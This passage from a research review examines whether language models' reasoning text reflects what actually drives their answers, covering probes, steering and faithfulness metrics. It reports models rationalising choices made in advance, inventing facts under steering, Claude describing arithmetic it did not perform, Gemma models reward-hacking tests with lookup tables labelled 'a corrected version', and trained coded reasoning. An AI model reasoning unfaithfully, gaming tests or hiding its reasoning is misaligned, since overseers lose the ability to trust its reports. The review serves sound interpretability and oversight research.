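A good score shows that the activations contain enough information to predict the order, but not that the agent uses this information. To test that, an experimenter has to change the activations. One method, called steering, takes the average activations from runs that ended in B, subtracts the average from runs that ended in A, and adds a multiple of the difference while the model runs:

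new activations = old activations + α × (average for B − average for A)

The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α pushes towards A. If the push changes more orders than an equally strong push in an unrelated direction, the difference between the averages captures something that influences the order. Experimenters can also remove a direction from the activations. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), removing the direction for the answer made right answers wrong or wrong answers right in up to 23% of cases for a small Qwen model on mathematics problems, and in up to 55% for a larger DeepSeek model on another reasoning task.

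### Two calculations traced inside Claude

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how patterns in the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku influenced one another and the next token. Barez and colleagues cite two of these traces as evidence against the faithfulness of reasoning text, but only one concerns text the model wrote before its answer.

In that case, Claude had to multiply five by a cosine that it could not calculate. The user suggested that the answer was 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, but the trace showed that it had got this number by dividing 4 by five. The text presented 0.8 as the result of calculating the cosine, so it was false as well as incomplete.

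Barez and colleagues also count such cases as failures of causal relevance, but the trace shows only where the 0.8 came from. Claude may then have multiplied the written 0.8 by five or copied the 4 from the prompt. An experimenter could find out which by changing the 0.8 to 0.6 and checking whether Claude writes 3.

The other case was the sum 36 + 59, which Claude answered in one word. One set of patterns estimated the size of the sum, while another found its last digit from a memorised fact about adding 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When the user asked how it got the answer, Claude said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

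Claude explained its arithmetic only after answering and wrote no reasoning text, though Barez and colleagues treat the case as a shortcut missing from reasoning text. The case shows that a model can describe the method people learn at school when it used another one. If Claude had written out the carrying before it answered, it might have used the digits it wrote. Barez and colleagues accept that reasoning text that omits a shortcut can still be causally relevant.

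### Choices readable before the text begins

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, looked for early choices in two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Each model read requests from two collections, When2Call and BFCL, and decided whether to call a tool for each one. Before the models had written any reasoning, a probe predicted their choices with an AUROC above 0.90 for both models on both collections. The AUROC dipped early in the reasoning and was close to 1 by the end. The probe's early prediction matched its final one more than 80% of the time.

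Some of these requests came with no tools, or only with unsuitable ones. A probe could do well just by detecting this, because a model with no suitable tool will probably not call one. The model's activations may encode the lack of a suitable tool before the model has decided whether to make a call.

*Why2Speak* (2026), which studies a model that can act or abstain, checks for this problem by comparing its probe with a predictor that uses only text. Until three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, the probe scored between 0.64 and 0.68, statistically no better than the text predictor's 0.63, so early choices are not universal. At the end the probe scored 0.976, though by then it may have been detecting a conclusion the model had just written.

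Esakkiraja and colleagues then steered their models towards or away from calling a tool, using 100 new requests for each direction. The table shows how often the choice changed at the strongest setting.

| Model and requests | Steered away from a call | Steered towards a call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

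Steering in an unrelated direction, taken from a true-or-false task, changed no choices. The direction they found therefore does influence what the models do.

The reasoning text often changed to suit the new choice. One user asked Qwen to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Qwen normally explained that it couldn't play music. Under steering, it reasoned that the request must be meant for the volume tool, and set the volume to 100. Two language models judged how such texts had changed. They agreed on 58 of the 62 When2Call cases where steering made Qwen call a tool, and in 53 of those 58 they found that Qwen had invented facts, settings or user wishes.

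Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that the reasoning text often rationalises a choice the model has already made. But they kept steering while the model wrote, so steering may have changed the text, and the text may then have changed the choice. On When2Call, steering Qwen towards a tool call succeeded 62% of the time when it wrote reasoning and 29% when it did not. This gap suggests that the text contributed to the choice, although a longer output also gives the steering more tokens to act on.

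*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reports that probes detected answers in five small models before the models began reasoning. None of the models had special training in reasoning. The probes scored about 0.99 or higher when the models judged whether a sentence contained an anachronism, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where reasoning improved accuracy most.

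Steering changed these models' answers more often than random pushes of the same size did. Some of the resulting texts supported the wrong answer with an invented premise, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others gave true premises and then a conclusion that didn't follow. Cox and colleagues take these as a sign that steering changed the answer without acting through the argument. That seems right for those cases, but steering was still on when the model wrote its answer, so it may simply have made one answer word more likely. They suggest testing this by turning steering off before the answer phrase.

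### Text that continues after the answer is readable

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used three methods to predict the final choices of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B at each point in their reasoning text. They applied a probe to the model's activations from all the text so far. They also cut the text short and made the model choose. Finally, they had another language model read the text so far and report which choice it indicated, if any.

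On MMLU-Redux, whose academic questions mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answer were accurate almost from the start, long before the text indicated a choice. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, the accuracy of the probe, the forced answer and the choice indicated by the text began much lower and improved gradually, most closely together for DeepSeek-R1. In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 responses to MMLU-Redux, the probe was at least 90% confident in one answer throughout. One of these responses was to a question about what "New World Order" meant. The model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence barely moved.

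Boppana and colleagues call such text performative. Much of it was unnecessary for accuracy. On the easier questions, taking the probe's answer as soon as it was 95% confident saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of DeepSeek-R1's accuracy. However, the gap between the probe and the reader arises partly because the reader was told to predict an answer only if the text supported one, so that it would not solve the question itself. The gap therefore measures how late a choice appears in the text. Text isn't misleading just because it covers every option before stating a choice.

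Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut reasoning texts after each sentence and made the model answer. The model's confidence in its eventual answer usually jumped at a single sentence, on average nearer the middle of the text than the end. They call the steps after this jump epiphenomenal, meaning these steps have no effect on the answer.

Their own test shows that this claim is too strong. They altered numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on competition mathematics. Altering a fifth of the numbers after the jump changed 5% of the answers, but altering half changed 28%. Text before the jump mattered more, since altering half of its numbers changed 73% of the answers. The comparison isn't quite even, because they also deleted everything after the jump when they altered the earlier numbers, but left the earlier text intact when they altered the later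 ones.

### Inserted errors on easy and hard tasks

If models settle easy questions early, errors in their text should do less harm on easy tasks than on hard ones. Jia and Mu (2026) tested this in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, using questions that models had answered correctly. They put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The table shows how often the model then reached a wrong answer.

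| Model | School mathematics | Academic subjects | Hard reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

As Gemma's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 57.9% across the three groups, its dependence on the altered step rose. The academic questions, which all had the same format, give the best evidence that difficulty matters. Errors misled Gemma in 7.5% of cases on high-school psychology and 53.7% on global facts. The DeepSeek model, which was trained on a reasoning model's outputs, resisted errors much better and did not follow the same order.

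Some of these figures are too high because the automatic scoring marked some correct answers on the hard reasoning tasks as errors. In a random sample, two people judged 24% of Gemma's continuations on these tasks to be misled, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. They judged 15% to be misled on academic subjects and none on school mathematics, so the trend remains but is less steep.

Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation they could explain to difficulty and 0.8% to the kind of error. But they measured difficulty by which of four groups a task belonged to, so the 98.8% also includes the effects of any other differences between the groups. The kind of error clearly mattered on long arithmetic problems, where wrong numbers misled Gemma 64.5% of the time and wrong verbal claims 18.6%.

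They conclude that the model ignores its own reasoning on easy tasks. But the model may have recovered by writing new, correct steps, as it may have in the earlier experiments with inserted mistakes.

Jia and Mu also looked inside Gemma, where a probe predicted with 86.2% accuracy whether the model would follow an inserted error. Steering along the direction found by such a probe changed almost nothing, and random directions had as little effect. When they steered along eight directions at once, 14 of 57 continuations that had followed the error no longer did so. The probe may have detected something that accompanies being misled, such as the difficulty of the question, rather than the cause.

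### From an early answer to idle text

Reasoning may still affect an answer that is readable before the reasoning begins, because the early answer may be only a leaning. Boppana and colleagues describe a question about the programming language Python in which DeepSeek-R1 at first favoured an answer that was right for version 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. At step 38 the text turned to version 3, which the question had asked about, and the text and the probe's prediction both changed to another answer. Scalena and colleagues found many texts in which the model would have given an answer partway through that was different from its final one, with an average probability of 0.69.

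In DeepSeek-R1's responses to the easier questions, phrases that signal reconsideration or sudden realisation were about half as common per step when the probe was confident throughout as in the other responses. This suggests the phrases often accompany real uncertainty. It is unclear whether they cause the probe's shifts, because they came before the shifts in some models and datasets and after them in others.

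An answer decoded from a model's activations may also have little to do with its final choice, because the probe might instead be detecting the next word the model will write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers and recorded its activations just before it named a wrong candidate. Probes identified the name it was about to write 96.6% of the time, but its final answer only 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. Replacing these activations with ones from just before another candidate's name made the model write that name instead in 70% of cases, but changed its final answer in only 0.5%.

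This does not explain every early answer. On academic questions, Han and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's final answer was easier to read from its internal state than the option it would mention next, even before the text had mentioned any option.

The text can still matter when the model has a strong and stable leaning toward an answer. If the model uses the text to check that leaning and finds nothing wrong, the text can control the outcome without changing it, like Frankfurt's coasting driver. Such a text would look performative by the measures of Boppana and colleagues, because a probe would give the same answer throughout and cutting the text short would not change it. Stopping early removes this check, and the 3% of accuracy that DeepSeek-R1 lost may include cases where the remaining text would have corrected a mistake.

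The experiments by Cox and colleagues show that reasoning text can change a model's early answer. On the anachronism questions, where probes could predict the answer almost perfectly in advance, reasoning edited to imply the opposite changed more than half of each model's answers, though the models may only have copied the conclusion the edit implied. A predictable answer can also depend entirely on the text, because a model may reliably write the steps it needs, as the resampling experiments showed.

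To separate these possibilities, an experimenter has to change the leaning and the text independently. Suppose the supplier agent leans towards B and its text checks B without discussing A. The experimenter could steer the activations towards A only at the last position of the prompt, then supply the original text word for word. If the order changed, the leaning must have affected it directly. In a separate run, the experimenter could leave the leaning alone and supply a text that finds a serious fault in B.

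| What determines the order | No change | Leaning switched to A, same text | Same leaning, text finds a fault in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leaning alone | B | A | B |
| The text alone | B | B | A |
| The leaning, unless the text finds a fault | B | A | A |

The steering experiments described above cannot distinguish these rows, because the steering continued while the models wrote. In the proposed test, a probe should confirm that the brief push switched the leaning, since otherwise an unchanged order would mean little. The fault should fit the prompt, because models may discount text that doesn't. The new text should not recommend A, because the agent could simply copy that recommendation. Letting the agent write a fresh text after the push would also show whether the leaning influences what it writes.

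## Studies that measure several properties of the same text

Most of the experiments so far test one property at a time, each on its own texts and models. A few studies apply several measures to the same texts, or check the measures against texts whose properties are supposedly known. The measures often give conflicting results, sometimes because the properties differ and sometimes because a measure doesn't measure the property it is named after.

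### Three conditions on the flow of information

In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley ask whether information from the prompt reaches the answer through the reasoning text or directly. They want it to pass through the reasoning text. They write P for the prompt, C for the reasoning text and A for the answer. Their conditions rest on two quantities from information theory.

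Entropy measures uncertainty about an outcome:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here *p* is the probability of each possible outcome, and the result is in bits. If the supplier agent is equally likely to order from either supplier, the entropy of its order is 1 bit. If it has a 90% chance of ordering from B, the entropy is 0.47 bits, and if the order is certain, it is zero. H(A|C) is the average uncertainty about the answer that remains after someone reads the text.

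Mutual information measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. I(P;A|C) is how much the prompt tells us about the answer once we have read the text:

I(P;A|C) = H(A|C) − H(A|P,C)

Suppose the agent always writes that the two offers are equally good, then orders from whichever supplier the manager likes. If the manager likes each supplier in half of the prompts, someone who reads only the text has 1 bit of uncertainty about which supplier the agent chose. Reading the prompt too removes that uncertainty, so I(P;A|C) is 1 bit.

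The three conditions are:

- Sufficiency: H(A|C) is low, so the text nearly settles what the answer is.
- Completeness: I(P;A|C) is close to zero, so the prompt adds almost nothing to what the text reveals about the answer.
- Necessity: A depends causally on C, so changing the text changes the answer.

Their necessity is the same as causal relevance, but their completeness differs from the completeness defined earlier. Suppose the remark about the manager leads the agent to write a case for B, and the order follows the text. For a reader who has the text, the prompt then gives no further information about the order, so the text is complete in their sense even though it never mentions the manager.

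Jia, Benton and Easley call the three conditions logically independent. That is not quite true of the first two, because I(P;A|C) can never be larger than H(A|C), so a text from which the answer can be inferred with certainty is automatically complete in their sense. A value of zero for I(P;A|C) also doesn't prove that the prompt has no direct effect on the answer. For example, the text may report the manager's taste while the order depends only on the remark in the prompt. A reader can still work out the order from the text, so the prompt adds no further information.

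### Masks and gradients

These quantities are averages over many prompts and texts, so the researchers use substitutes they can calculate for a single text. For sufficiency, they give the text without the prompt to a separate reference model and calculate the entropy of its answer. A separate model is a better test of whether the text would inform an outsider.

For the other two conditions, completeness and necessity, they mask part of the model's attention. One mask stops the answer from attending to the prompt, and another stops it from attending to the text. They measure how much each mask changes the answer's probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows the more they differ. The text counts as complete if the first mask changes the probabilities little, and as necessary if the second changes them a lot.

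The first mask leaves the less obvious direct path open, because positions in the reasoning text can still attend to the prompt and pass on information from it.

The researchers also use gradients, which measure how strongly the answer's score responds to a tiny change in the numbers that represent a token. They add up the sizes of the gradients and calculate what share comes from the prompt and what share from the text. If the prompt contributes 30, the text 60 and the answer's own tokens 10, the shares are 0.3 and 0.6. The researchers treat a small prompt share as evidence of completeness and a large text share as evidence of necessity. But both are shares of one total, so when one rises the other usually falls, and they are hardly separate evidence for two properties. A long text may also get a large share just because it has more tokens.

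### A ranking that came out backwards

To check the measures, Jia, Benton and Easley compared Qwen3-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B on graduate-level science questions where a hint had changed the model's answer. They used four language models to judge whether each reasoning text acknowledged the hint's influence. Qwen's did in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek's in 54.3%, so the researchers expected Qwen to score better on every measure. It did on the entropy and gradient measures, but DeepSeek scored clearly better on the masking measure of necessity, because blocking access to the reasoning text changed its answers more than Qwen's.

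They conclude that this measure is biased and unreliable on its own. That may be true, but the comparison can't establish it, because the judges assessed whether the texts admitted the hint, while necessity is about whether the text affected the answer. Qwen may have taken its answer straight from the hint in the prompt and also mentioned the hint in its text. It would then be more open than DeepSeek and less dependent on what it wrote, which matches the "backwards" ranking. Also, with only two models to rank, even an uninformative measure has a 50% chance of getting the order right.

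In a model that had become almost certain of its answers, the masking measure of completeness depended heavily on how certain the model was, and it rose and fell irregularly. The gradient measure varied more smoothly, so the researchers rely mainly on gradients.

### A text that says only "The answer is B"

Suppose the manager's remark leads the supplier agent to write only "The answer is B", and the agent then copies B into its order. The text is sufficient because a reader can tell from it what the order will be. It is complete in the information-flow sense because the prompt adds no further information about the order. It is also necessary if changing B to A in the text would change the order. The text can then meet all three conditions without giving a reason for the order or mentioning anything that influenced it.

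The conditions apply to the step from the text to the order, but the remark had its effect earlier, when the agent wrote the text. Closing the direct path means the remark can influence the order only through the text, but the text still might not disclose that influence. Even if it did, it would not explain the order, because a list of influences doesn't show which one prevails when they conflict.

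Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, use a test of sufficiency. They delete the stated answer from the text, then have a second model answer twice, once from the question and the remaining text and once from the remaining text alone. The text passes if the two answers agree. A bare answer would probably fail, because only words like "The answer is" would remain and the second model would have to guess when it couldn't see the question. An argument about price and delivery could still pass without mentioning the manager. A text that argued for A could also pass even if the order went to B, because the formula compares the second model's two answers only with each other.

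Their measure of causal importance is easier to game. They cut the text after each token, compare the probability of the final answer at that point with its probability after the whole text, and average the differences. The score is high if the answer becomes likely only near the end. If the agent didn't already lean towards B, three hundred words of filler followed by "so B" would get a very high score.

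Yu and colleagues measured the causal importance and sufficiency of reasoning texts from the small model Qwen2.5-3B during reinforcement learning on 40 kinds of puzzle, with rewards only for right answers. Causal importance fell on 19 kinds and sufficiency on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On matrix puzzles, for example, accuracy could improve while the texts shrank to vague plans. Where both measures were low after training, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well or better. So rewarding right answers trains a model to use its text only if the text helps it answer correctly. A little training on good reasoning texts before reinforcement learning raised both measures. Adding the measures to the reward also raised them, without reducing accuracy.

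### Training that favours the path through the text

Jia, Benton and Easley also tried to make models depend more on their reasoning text. They left the model's attempts and rewards as they were and changed only how training adjusted the weights afterwards. They tried four changes:

- The update mask stops the answer from attending to the prompt while training calculates the adjustment.
- The gradient mask leaves that attention in place but stops training from directly reinforcing it.
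- The CoT gradient lets only the text's positions contribute directly to the adjustment.
- FACT disturbs the prompt's activations and trains the model to cope with the disturbance.

In one task, a small Gemma model did arithmetic with a professor's guess as a hint. The guess was right 75% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to follow the hint even when the hint was wrong, and the hint seldom appeared in its reasoning text. All four changes made the hint appear more often and improved the measures of all three conditions. The CoT gradient improved completeness and necessity most, and greatly improved accuracy when the hint was wrong.

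The researchers then altered the hint's value in either the prompt or the text. Under ordinary training, the copy in the prompt came to matter more than the one in the text. The first three changes largely prevented this, but FACT did so less consistently.

The mention rate is weaker evidence than it looks because a text counted as mentioning the hint if it contained the hint's value, which in arithmetic is also a possible answer. If the professor guessed 42, a text saying only "the answer is 42" would count. Part of the increase may therefore come from texts that state the answer more often.

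In the second task, Gemma models repaired faulty programs and earned rewards for passing tests they could see. They learned to cheat by writing a lookup table of the expected outputs, which fails on any other input. The table shows the results for the 4B model.

| Training | Lookup table appears in the reasoning text | Effect on the measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Almost never | Baseline |
| Update mask | Much more often | Smaller share for the prompt, and one of the two largest for the text |
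| Gradient mask | Almost never | Larger share for the prompt than with the other three changes |
| CoT gradient | Much more often, and most steadily | Lowest entropy, and a smaller share for the prompt |
| FACT | Much more often | Smaller share for the prompt, and one of the two largest for the text |

None of the changes stopped the cheating. In the paper's printed example, the texts from three altered models contain complaints about unhandled edge cases or wrong loop ranges, followed by the lookup table, presented as "a corrected version". An overseer could spot the cheat in those texts, but also in the finished programs, which contain the same table. The text serves as a draft of the answer, so it meets the three conditions much as the bare "B" does.

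The best evidence that the effect carries over to new situations comes from Qwen2.5-7B, which was trained on mathematics problems without hints. When the researchers later inserted wrong hints, the version trained with the CoT gradient followed them about as often as the ordinary version. During ordinary training, the model's reasoning texts became less likely to mention the hints it followed, but with the CoT gradient, about 90% of its reasoning texts contained some sign of the hint.

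### Agreement with expert labels

*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) is a set of reasoning texts that experts labelled as faithful or unfaithful. Its results on logic questions show little agreement between these labels and the usual editing tests. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement, the test that inserts mistakes scored between 6 and 30 for four models, and the test that removes steps scored below zero for three of them.

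*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) tested measures of faithfulness against expert labels. The step-removal measure deletes each step in turn and averages the change in the answer's probability, so a high score should indicate a faithful text. Its AUROC for detecting unfaithful texts was 0.349, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, because the texts that experts called unfaithful tended to score higher. Knowing whether the answer was wrong identified unfaithful texts better than any such measure, with an AUROC of 0.696, because 69% of the texts labelled unfaithful led to wrong answers.

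The measure did worst on correct answers, where faithful texts had an average score of 0.230 and unfaithful ones 0.405. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that solved the problem itself can work out a deleted step again, while one defending an answer it couldn't reach alone cannot. This is another case of overdetermination, and it would make the most capable reasoning appear to have the least effect on the answer.

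They found the same reversal in their own test. Two models first got a problem wrong, then gave the right answer after a hint that their text did not mention. These texts scored as more faithful under step removal than texts from problems the models had solved unaided. The comparison favours their explanation, because the unaided texts come from problems the models could already solve. The hint also may not account for all the correct answers in the other texts, since the models solved 59% of those problems on a second attempt without it.

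The expert labels may also be inaccurate. The experts could not see what caused an answer, and they may have judged a text more harshly when they knew the answer was wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg warned against relying on human judgement for this reason. A language model that read the texts agreed with the labels better than any other method, but it may just have relied on the same features of the writing as the experts did. Its AUROC was 0.782 overall, 0.830 on right answers and 0.679 on wrong ones.

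### Texts with a known history

Zaman and Srivastava tried to test faithfulness measures without relying on human opinion. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025), they edited facts inside models to create pairs of explanations, one faithful and one not, and checked which one each measure scored higher. According to Angdembay and colleagues, prominent measures often did no better than chance.

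Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026), in *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, designed tasks in which the output shows which intermediate calculations the model must have made. They labelled 3,066 texts from ten models this way. Most faithfulness metrics performed close to chance. The best metric for whole texts reached an AUROC of 0.70, and the best for single steps, a different metric, reached 0.59.

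*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) applied the same measures to two collections of reasoning texts, and the rankings reversed. In one collection, experts judged the reasoning as a whole. Part of the other consists of answers that followed a misleading hint, and a text there counts as faithful if it acknowledges relying on the hint, so the label covers completeness about one influence. With Qwen3 reading the texts, a measure that cuts the text short had an AUROC of 0.77 on expert-labelled questions about common misconceptions but 0.53 on the hint texts. Information gain, a measure based on output probabilities, scored 0.58 and 0.85. A measure can evidently track one kind of faithfulness and miss another. However, other models had written the texts, so the scores describe how the texts affected Qwen3, not how they affected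 the models that wrote them.

In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) trained models to have particular faults. Each model worked on puzzles that a similar model rarely solved without reasoning.

| Trained fault | How the researchers produced it | Measure that detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc text | The prompt already contained the right answer | Removing the text made little difference |
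| Text in code | The training texts replaced numbers and key words according to a codebook | Paraphrasing the text made the answer less likely |
| Irrelevant text | The training texts reasoned about a different puzzle | Swapping in other irrelevant text made little difference |

Each measure detected the fault it was meant to detect, though some signals appeared late in training and others faded. The first result is close to guaranteed, because the prompt still contained the answer when the researchers removed the text, so any model that could read the prompt would do well. The result doesn't prove that the text had no effect when it was present, since the model may have copied the answer from the text's last line. The coded texts are a better test, because the model depended on wording whose ordinary meaning didn't show how the model used it.

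### Raising one score and checking the others

If all these measures captured a single property, training a model to do better on one should improve its scores on the rest. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, using three small models and two sets of questions. They trained each model to prefer the texts that scored best on one measure, then tested it on the others.

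Training on one of the four basic edits improved another edit's score in 45 of 72 cases on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions, so gains did not reliably carry over from one edit to another. Some conflict is expected because a changed answer raises the score for inserted mistakes, truncation and filler but lowers it for paraphrasing. A model that becomes more sensitive to its text in general may therefore gain on three tests and lose on the fourth.

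Training on the unlearning test, which removes the knowledge behind a step from the model's weights, carried over better to the other tests. It improved their scores in 24 of 30 cases on science questions and 23 of 25 on logic questions, and Sun and colleagues recommend it as the more general training target. Most of the improved scores still measure whether the text or the knowledge in it affects the answer. Sun and colleagues left out hint tests because those results depend so much on how one recognises a mention of the hint, so their experiment doesn't show whether such training would make a model disclose more in its text.

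### Which combinations have turned up

The table lists ways in which a text can have one property without another, with the best case from the experiments so far.

| Combination | Real case |
|---|---|
| Causally relevant but incomplete | In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, hints that the text never mentioned still changed answers partly by changing the text |
| Good argument but incomplete | Small models wrote valid arguments for right answers without mentioning the user's guess that had led them there |
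| Useful by its presence but not its content | Only in models trained for it: those of Liu and colleagues solved puzzles after reasoning about a different one, though it is unclear how much they needed any text |
| Relevant through its wording but misleading to a reader | Only in models trained for it: the coded texts of Liu and colleagues |
| Predictive but not causal | Explanations written after an answer helped observers about as much as reasoning text did on general knowledge questions |
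| Causal but not predictive | Not shown for a single text: GPT-5.2's principle of inaction failed to predict its next choice, but nobody edited the principle to see whether it had produced the first |
| Mentioned but idle | Not shown for a single text: Qwen3-8B admitted more hints than DeepSeek's model and depended less on its text |
| Sufficient and necessary but without reasons | Not shown for a whole text: the nearest case is a model choosing a board-game move, which rarely changed when researchers deleted the deeper analysis |
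| Complete but a poor guide to related cases | Not shown, since nobody has known every influence on a real model's answer |
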